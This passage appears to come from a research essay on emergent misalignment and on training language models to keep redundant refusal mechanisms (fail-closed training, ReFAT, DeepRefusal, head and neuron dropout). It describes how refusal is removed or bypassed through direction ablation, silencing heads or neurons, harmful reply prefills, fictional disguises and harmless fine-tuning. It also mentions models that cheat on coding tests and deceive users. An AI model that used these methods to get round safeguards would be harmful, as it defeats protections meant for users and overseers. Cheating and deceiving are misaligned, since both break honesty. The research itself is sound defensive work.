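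A direction can also remain usable after fine-tuning has damaged the behavior it is needed to repair. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after fine-tuning on risky financial data. The researchers steered it with an honesty direction from the original, aligned model. One steering method raised its honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4%, above the original model's 56.3%, but cut its rate of misaligned answers by less than half, to 24.2%.

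The best evidence that good conduct spreads comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues. Their training on beneficial traits improved the model's scores on 44 of 53 independently built tests. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, though three scores got significantly worse. In a narrower experiment, where the beneficial data concerned only health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

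The rewards seem to have caused the improvement, because training on the same conversations with rewards for general helpfulness brought no significant gains. More frequent refusals explain at most part of the improvement. The model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the comparison model, but it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when only the questions that neither model refused were counted.

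The training also seemed to limit the later spread of misconduct. The researchers used bad medical advice to fine-tune both the trained model and a version from before any reinforcement learning. Average scores on the health tests dropped by similar amounts, 0.26 and 0.33. On three tests of general conduct, the trained model lost only 0.10 on average, while the earlier version lost 0.36. The comparison does not isolate the beneficial traits, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have had this effect.

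If one internal variable determined all of a model's behavior, its scores on different alignment tests should rise and fall together. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between such tests was 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, but low enough that much of the variation could have separate causes.

Owain Evans, who was on the team that discovered emergent misalignment, told Qureshi (2026) that he expects the effects of narrow good training to spread much as those of narrow bad training do. But in practice, he said, almost any of the many kinds of bad behaviour is a problem, while companies want one very particular kind of good behaviour, almost without exception. If a billion people use a chatbot and it seriously misbehaves towards one in a thousand, that is a million people. Training that makes a model generally decent may therefore be a useful start but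 still fall far short of what companies want.

### Good news, and about what?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, was unexpectedly positive about emergent misalignment in February 2025. thezvi quotes him calling it "possibly" the best AI news of the year so far. He interpreted it as a sign that good qualities, including skills such as writing secure code, were becoming tangled together in a "central preference vector". If a model's values are tightly linked, developers can shape them by training its outward behaviour, but if they are only loosely connected, changing one barely affects the rest.

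He expected this to extend the period in which AI systems are useful and still safe, without changing what superintelligence would eventually do. He also saw a risk that breaking one of its trained rules would turn a model bad in general. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind considered the discovery bad news, partly because developers would have to watch every round of training for unintended effects elsewhere.

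The website for If Anyone Builds It, the book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, later called the result a minor positive update. The site expresses doubt that a concept of goodness would drive a model's behaviour, and it also questions whether the direction represents goodness at all. The direction might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. Ordinary test questions would rarely reveal the difference, but a very capable system that pursued the direction as far as it could might produce terrible outcomes.

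Directions are easy to mislabel. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes one that raised a model's average evil rating from 3.14 to 4.9 when the prompt told the model to play an evil character. When the model played its usual assistant, the same direction left the rating at 1.02, practically the bottom of the scale. The direction strengthened whichever character was active, so a monitor that used it to detect evil would raise false alarms about the assistant.

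Some researchers think that models have learned something close to real goodness. In the 2026 forum post *Dialogue*, davidad, an AI safety researcher, says that the leading models have grasped a natural concept of the good, though they don't apply it reliably and often try to deceive users. His opponent replies that neither humans nor models have found such a concept, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations. Part of davidad's confidence comes from long conversations with the models, but his opponent objects that a model's answers tend to reflect the person talking to it.

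### Ten behaviours that fail together

A shared sense of good and bad can be both a danger and a safeguard because it makes behaviours succeed or fail together. Suppose a developer trains ten behaviours, such as admitting mistakes and not cheating on tests, and each has a 90% chance of turning out well. The behaviours might depend on ten separate mechanisms, on a single one, or on something in between. In the in-between case, there might be a 5% chance of a shared fault that ruins all ten, with separate faults bringing each behaviour's total risk of failure to 10%.

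| Invented example | Ten mechanisms | Partly shared | One mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number that turn out well | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Chance that all ten turn out well | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

If even one failure is intolerable, the single mechanism is much better, because something goes wrong only 10% of the time instead of 65%. But the worst case is a model that fails at everything, and with separate mechanisms this practically never happens. Partial failures are also easier to survive. A model that cheats on a test but is still honest may admit it when asked, whereas one that has also lost its honesty will lie about it.

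A shared mechanism also makes testing more informative, because a developer who finds that one behaviour is sound knows that the other nine are too. If each behaviour had its own mechanism, there would still be a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine had failed.

This advantage depends on the fault showing up in the test. Evans's team trained a model on recipes in which the fish and seafood dishes contained something poisonous and the rest were harmless. The model gave sensible advice, such as freelancing, when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

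## Can models be trained to keep redundant safeguards?

Developers can disable a safeguard during training and reward the model for refusing without it. If this produces a working backup with few drawbacks, premise 4 describes a result of current training methods rather than a limit on what networks can learn.

Gradient starvation is a reason to expect that models can be trained to keep redundant safeguards, because a weaker cue gets a learning signal again once the stronger one is removed. Ordinary dropout rarely removes a whole cue, so several research groups have located the part of the model that carries refusal and deliberately removed it.

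### Ten rounds of removal

Coalson and Hong do this repeatedly. Each round of their fail-closed training has three steps.

1. They search the current model for a direction that causes refusal when added and prevents it when removed.
2. They remove this direction, and every direction from earlier rounds, at all layers and tokens while the model processes harmful prompts.
3. They fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests with all these directions missing, and to keep answering harmless requests as before.

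Suppose a toy model's activations have three coordinates, and a harmful prompt produces the activation (4, 5, 2). The first two rounds found the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing only the newer direction, (0, 1, 0), leaves (4, 0, 2), so the model can go back to refusing through the first direction. Removing both leaves (0, 0, 2), so any new refusal signal has to use the third coordinate.

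The fine-tuning step minimises the sum of two losses. For a harmful prompt x with an approved refusal y, the first is

safety loss = −Σ log f(yₜ | x, earlier tokens; r₁ … rₖ removed)

where f is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal, and k is the number of rounds so far. For a harmless prompt, with nothing removed, the second is

utility loss = Σ KL(original model's probabilities ‖ trained model's probabilities)

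The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Without the second loss, a model could keep the first low by refusing everything.

The training set has 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, 200 of which sound dangerous. In most cases the model being trained wrote the answers. When the researchers used ready-made answers instead, Gemma 2 2B gave nearly twice as many harmful answers under attack. They ran ten rounds on each model and kept the version that did best on 50 separate harmful requests.

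They then tested five models against six kinds of adversarial prompt. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer.

| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, fail-closed | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% → 88% |
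| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% → 96% |

The average attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. The trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, averaged across two sets. Compliance with ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 98.4% to 97.5%. Compliance with the 50 requests that only sound dangerous fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, and two models account for most of that drop. Average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning went from 63.4% to 62.9%.

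The training takes little data or compute. Each round covers about 10,000 examples, a tiny fraction of a developer's normal post-training, and each step takes about twice the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. With a quarter of the data, Gemma 2 2B still reached 2.2%. Training small adapters with about 5% as many parameters as the model worked about as well as changing all the weights. Ordinary models of this size therefore lack a backup because ordinary training doesn't reward learning one, not because they lack capacity or because a backup takes too much compute.

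### Are the new directions independent?

One of the two versions of Llama 3 8B mentioned earlier collapsed when it lost its ten refusal directions. While training it, Coalson and Hong blocked only the newest direction in each round, so the model could keep relying on the older ones. The other version, trained with the full method, gave harmful answers to only 1% of harmful requests after losing its ten directions.

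That 1% is strong evidence that refusal does not need any of the ten directions, but weaker evidence that the ten back each other up. The last round of training had rewarded the model for refusing with exactly these directions removed, so the test repeated a training condition with new requests. Whatever still produced the refusals lay outside the ten and could be a single mechanism. In Llama 3 8B, the last five directions hardly responded to harmful prompts, and the researchers suspect that later rounds of training taught the model non-linear ways of refusing that a search for directions cannot find.

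Three of the directions, each added on its own, made Llama 3 8B refuse more than 90% of harmless requests. Each can therefore cause refusal, but this does not show that any of them would naturally do so if the others failed. The researchers did not test this directly, which would mean leaving one direction working and disabling everything else that produces refusals.

Removing a single direction, found by the search method or by the mean difference, let through at most 1.5% of harmful requests in three of the four models tested. In Llama 3 8B, removing the searched direction let through 17%, more than removing all ten training directions together. The search probably found a direction that the training had not covered. Even so, 17% is far less than the 93% let through when the searched direction was removed from the original model.

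The redundancy also extends to neurons, which the training never targeted. When the researchers silenced the neurons most specific to harmful prompts, three of the four original models complied with at least 85% of harmful requests while losing less than 8% of their general accuracy. The trained models typically lost about 19% before they reached that level of compliance. The training made refusal harder to remove without damaging the rest of the model, so refusal is less of a single point of failure by the definition used here.

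### Hardening one direction

Two earlier methods removed a single direction during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. ReFAT recomputes the mean-difference direction every four training steps and removes it from a random share of the harmful examples. The team used 5,000 harmful prompts, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 that only sound dangerous. The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers after the direction was removed.

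| Model | Original | Same training, nothing removed | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column shows that extra practice at refusing explains only part of the improvement, and almost none of it in Llama. ReFAT needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning. Compliance with dangerous-sounding requests changed by at most four points. With its refusal direction removed, the trained Llama sometimes began a reply in a cheerful, willing tone but then declined, so its refusal no longer depended entirely on the first few words.

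*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, which computes one direction in advance and removes it at random layers and tokens. Its training set has 2,000 harmful prompts, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 chosen to discourage needless refusals. The researchers varied the removal probability p in Llama 3 8B.

| p | Harmful answers, direction removed | Harmless borderline requests refused |
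|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The backup appears quite suddenly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. The method draws once for the layer and once for the token, and removes the direction only if both draws succeed, so the chance of removal at any given layer and token is p². That is 9% at p = 0.3 and 25% at p = 0.5. At the lower setting, the model could probably still use the direction in enough places that it had little need for an alternative. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the model refuses more harmless requests when training removes the direction more often.

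DeepRefusal also trains on replies that start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. When Xie and colleagues left these out, Llama 3 8B still refused without its refusal direction, but it gave harmful answers 83.7% of the time when someone else wrote the start of the reply. The fail-closed version of the same model did so at a similar rate, 83.5% to 87.5%. Its refusals survived the loss of ten directions but still depended on how the reply began. For Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, fail-closed training alone kept the rate at or below 5.5%, so this dependence varies between models.

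Coalson and Hong compared DeepRefusal with their own method and with three defences that do not target refusal directions. The first column of figures is an average over all five models and six attacks, and the second is an average over four models and two ways of finding the refusal direction.

| Training | Attack success | Harmful answers, one direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
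| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 95.4% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 11.1% | 12.1% | 77.8% |
| Disturbing the input's internal representation | 4.5% | 5.4% | 70.5% |
| Disturbing activations | 2.1% | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 76.9% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 2.5% | 88.5% |

Training that disturbs activations resisted adversarial prompts almost as well as fail-closed training, and the difference of 0.44 points narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Yet it left Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B dependent on one direction. When the mean difference was removed, both models gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. A low attack success rate is therefore poor evidence of redundancy. Training that disturbs the input gave considerable protection against losing a direction, even though it never removes one. The clearest advantage of fail-closed training is that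 it provides both resistance to adversarial prompts and protection against losing a direction with fewer needless refusals.

### Spreading refusal over heads and neurons

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found a similar concentration in attention heads. They scored each head by how much of its output lay along the refusal direction, then silenced the highest-scoring ones. Llama 3 8B began to write detailed harmful answers when 50 of its 1,024 heads were silenced. In Llama 2, many of the same heads ranked near the top for all 50 harmful requests tested. Because the heads were chosen for writing to the refusal direction, silencing them is another way of weakening that direction, so the result is not independent evidence of a bottleneck.

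Their remedy is to apply dropout to whole attention heads. They fine-tuned four models on refusals to 256 harmful instructions, switching off each head with probability 0.5, and on ordinary instructions with every head active. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more gradually as the researchers silenced more heads. Success rates for four adversarial attacks fell from between 38% and 100% to 4% or less, except on Qwen2, where two attacks still succeeded 21% and 8% of the time. General test scores changed by about three points at most. On a deliberately hard set of harmless requests, refusals rose from 79% to 81% in Llama 2 and fell slightly in the other models.

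Random dropout rarely removes a whole mechanism. If eight heads carried most of the refusal signal, only one training step in 256 would drop all eight, and a typical step would drop about four. The model is therefore mostly trained to refuse with a weakened signal. This should push it to produce the same signal with more heads, or to refuse when the total signal is weaker, but it puts little pressure on the model to learn a different mechanism. The main comparison is with the original models, so it also does not separate the effect of dropout from the effect of training on 256 more examples of refusal.

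Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, switched off chosen neurons during training and ran the missing controls. To find the neurons that refusal relies on, they compared activations on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless. They froze these neurons and gradually switched them off, the most important first, while preference optimisation taught the rest of the model to prefer safe answers. All the chosen neurons were off by the end of training, and the researchers then switched them back on. The data consisted of 1,000 preference pairs, 850 ordinary instructions and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

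A separate model scored the trained models' replies to 313 harmful requests on a scale from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1 (specific and convincing). For neuron removal, the table uses each request's highest score across successive rounds of removal.

| Model | Neurons removed, before → after training | Three times as many removed, after training | Refusal direction removed, before → after training |
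|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The researchers searched each trained model again for the neurons to remove, so the test did not just repeat the training condition. The last column shows that the protection also carried over to removing a direction, which the training had never done. Fail-closed training showed a similar carry-over in the other direction, from directions to neurons. The two descriptions of refusal evidently overlap a good deal, and the backups are not specific to one method of removal.

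On Gemma 2 2B, the full method lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.23. The same preference training lowered it to 0.52 with no neurons switched off, to 0.50 with random neurons switched off, and to 0.38 with all the chosen neurons switched off at the start. Roughly two-fifths of the improvement therefore came from additional safety training, and most of the rest required switching off the right neurons. The side effects were small. Needless refusals rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma and stayed level or fell in the other three models, although Llama 3 8B lost 3.7 points on a science test and Llama 3.2 3B lost 3.2 on MMLU.

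Another approach is to change the refusals themselves. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) proposes teaching models longer refusals with more content, in the hope of spreading the safety signal over many dimensions. This fits Liu and colleagues' account of why models learn so little from short, uniform refusals.

### Attackers, larger models and later training

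Redundancy makes a model harder to attack, but a persistent attacker can still succeed. Coalson and Hong let an automated attack try up to 7,200 random variations of each request. It eventually succeeded on 14% of requests to the fail-closed Llama 2 7B, compared with 98% for the original model, and on 12% of requests to the fail-closed Gemma 2 2B, compared with 82% for the original. One of their six main attacks, which scrambles a request and has the model reconstruct it, still worked 21.5% of the time on the fail-closed Gemma 2 9B and accounted for almost four-fifths of that model's remaining failures.

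All these models have between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Coalson and Hong tested only models that answer without a written chain of thought, and they warn that reasoning models may refuse through different mechanisms. The method also worked on a newer model, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, where it reduced attack success from 46.0% to 1.9%. DeepRefusal reduced it slightly further, to 0.7%, but left the model answering only 38% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 100% after fail-closed training.

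The lack of tests involving later fine-tuning is a more serious gap. Xie and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from their tests, as do Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, and Coalson and Hong do not report testing it. This is concerning because Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo refusal, even in models with additional safety training. Removing a direction damages only one part of a model, but fine-tuning can change every pathway at once, so several backups might weaken together.

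Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, offer some evidence of how this could happen. While fine-tuning a Llama model to classify the sentiment of sentences, they compared the weight changes that would improve the task with those that would improve refusal. In a large fraction of steps the two conflicted, so a small step towards the task would by itself have made refusal slightly worse. Their method adds redundancy during the same fine-tuning. It repeatedly finds the neurons that best distinguish harmful prompts, silences them, and trains the model to refuse without them. When the two goals conflict, it removes the conflicting part of one of the weight changes. The method could help a developer who controls the fine-tuning, but the paper does not show that the redundancy would survive fine-tuning by someone who leaves out the safety objective.

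### One judgement behind many refusals

The new pathways are trained on the same kinds of harmful prompt as the old ones, so they may all depend on one earlier judgement that a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harm and refusal, and *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) cites similar work by Zheng and colleagues. If removing a refusal direction during training leaves the harm judgement intact, the model can satisfy the training by building another link from that judgement to refusal, without learning a second way to recognise harm.

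Adding links between a model's judgement that a request is harmful and its refusal would soon stop helping. Suppose the judgement misses 2% of harmful requests and each link fails independently 10% of the time. Then 11.8% of harmful requests get through with one link, 3.0% with two, 2.1% with three, and 2.0% with ten.

Some evidence fits this picture. In the fail-closed Llama 3 8B, the five most active refusal directions all weakened together under adversarial prompts. One attack reduced each by 10% to 15%. Two others reduced the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the remaining three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong stress that no attack suppressed all five completely, which is why the model kept refusing. But the directions would also be expected to weaken together if they shared an input. The common decline doesn't prove that they do, because these attacks were optimised against the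 trained model itself and may have found wordings that weakened several separate signals.

The remaining failures are of different kinds. Under one attack, the model often began to comply and then backed out, so it had evidently recognised the harm. Under others, which hide a request inside fiction or a persuasive justification, the model apparently did not recognise the harm, so no number of links to refusal would have helped. ReFAT's failures suggest another shared gap, because Yu and colleagues found that some successful attacks made the model answer in another language or in slang, whereas they had computed the direction from plain instructions.

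However, fail-closed training did particularly well on the fictional disguises. An attack that relies on them succeeded at most 4.0% of the time on any of the five models, but under every other defence it succeeded at least 17.5% of the time on at least one model. Coalson and Hong suggest that each new direction may have widened the range of things the model treats as harmful. Yu and colleagues describe their refusal direction as a predictor of harmfulness, so the training may also have removed part of the model's original judgement of harm along with the refusal signal. In that case, the model would have had to learn another way to recognise harm.

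Failures in these tests averaged 1.6%, so a shared judgement cannot have caused more than that. But this limit applies only to the attacks tested, and none of these studies removed the separate harm signal from a trained model to see whether the model would still refuse.

### Would this work for honesty?

Refusal is unusually easy to make redundant because developers have thousands of requests that a model should decline, an obvious safe answer to each, and a reliable way to find a direction that controls refusal. Honest advice and secure code have no standard answer that fits every case. Researchers also haven't found a single mechanism whose removal explains all misconduct, so it is less clear what to disable during training.

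Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report that their training raised scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, by 9 to 14 points in all four models. This does not show that the models gained a backup mechanism for honesty. The preference data alone may have caused the gain, since they did not report TruthfulQA scores for the control versions. Nobody disabled one mechanism for honesty to see whether another took over, either. Head dropout also made refusal more robust, but in Huang and colleagues' tests it changed TruthfulQA scores by less than half a point.

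Backups for refusal would also not have prevented the misconduct of Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models, in which refusal had mostly not failed.
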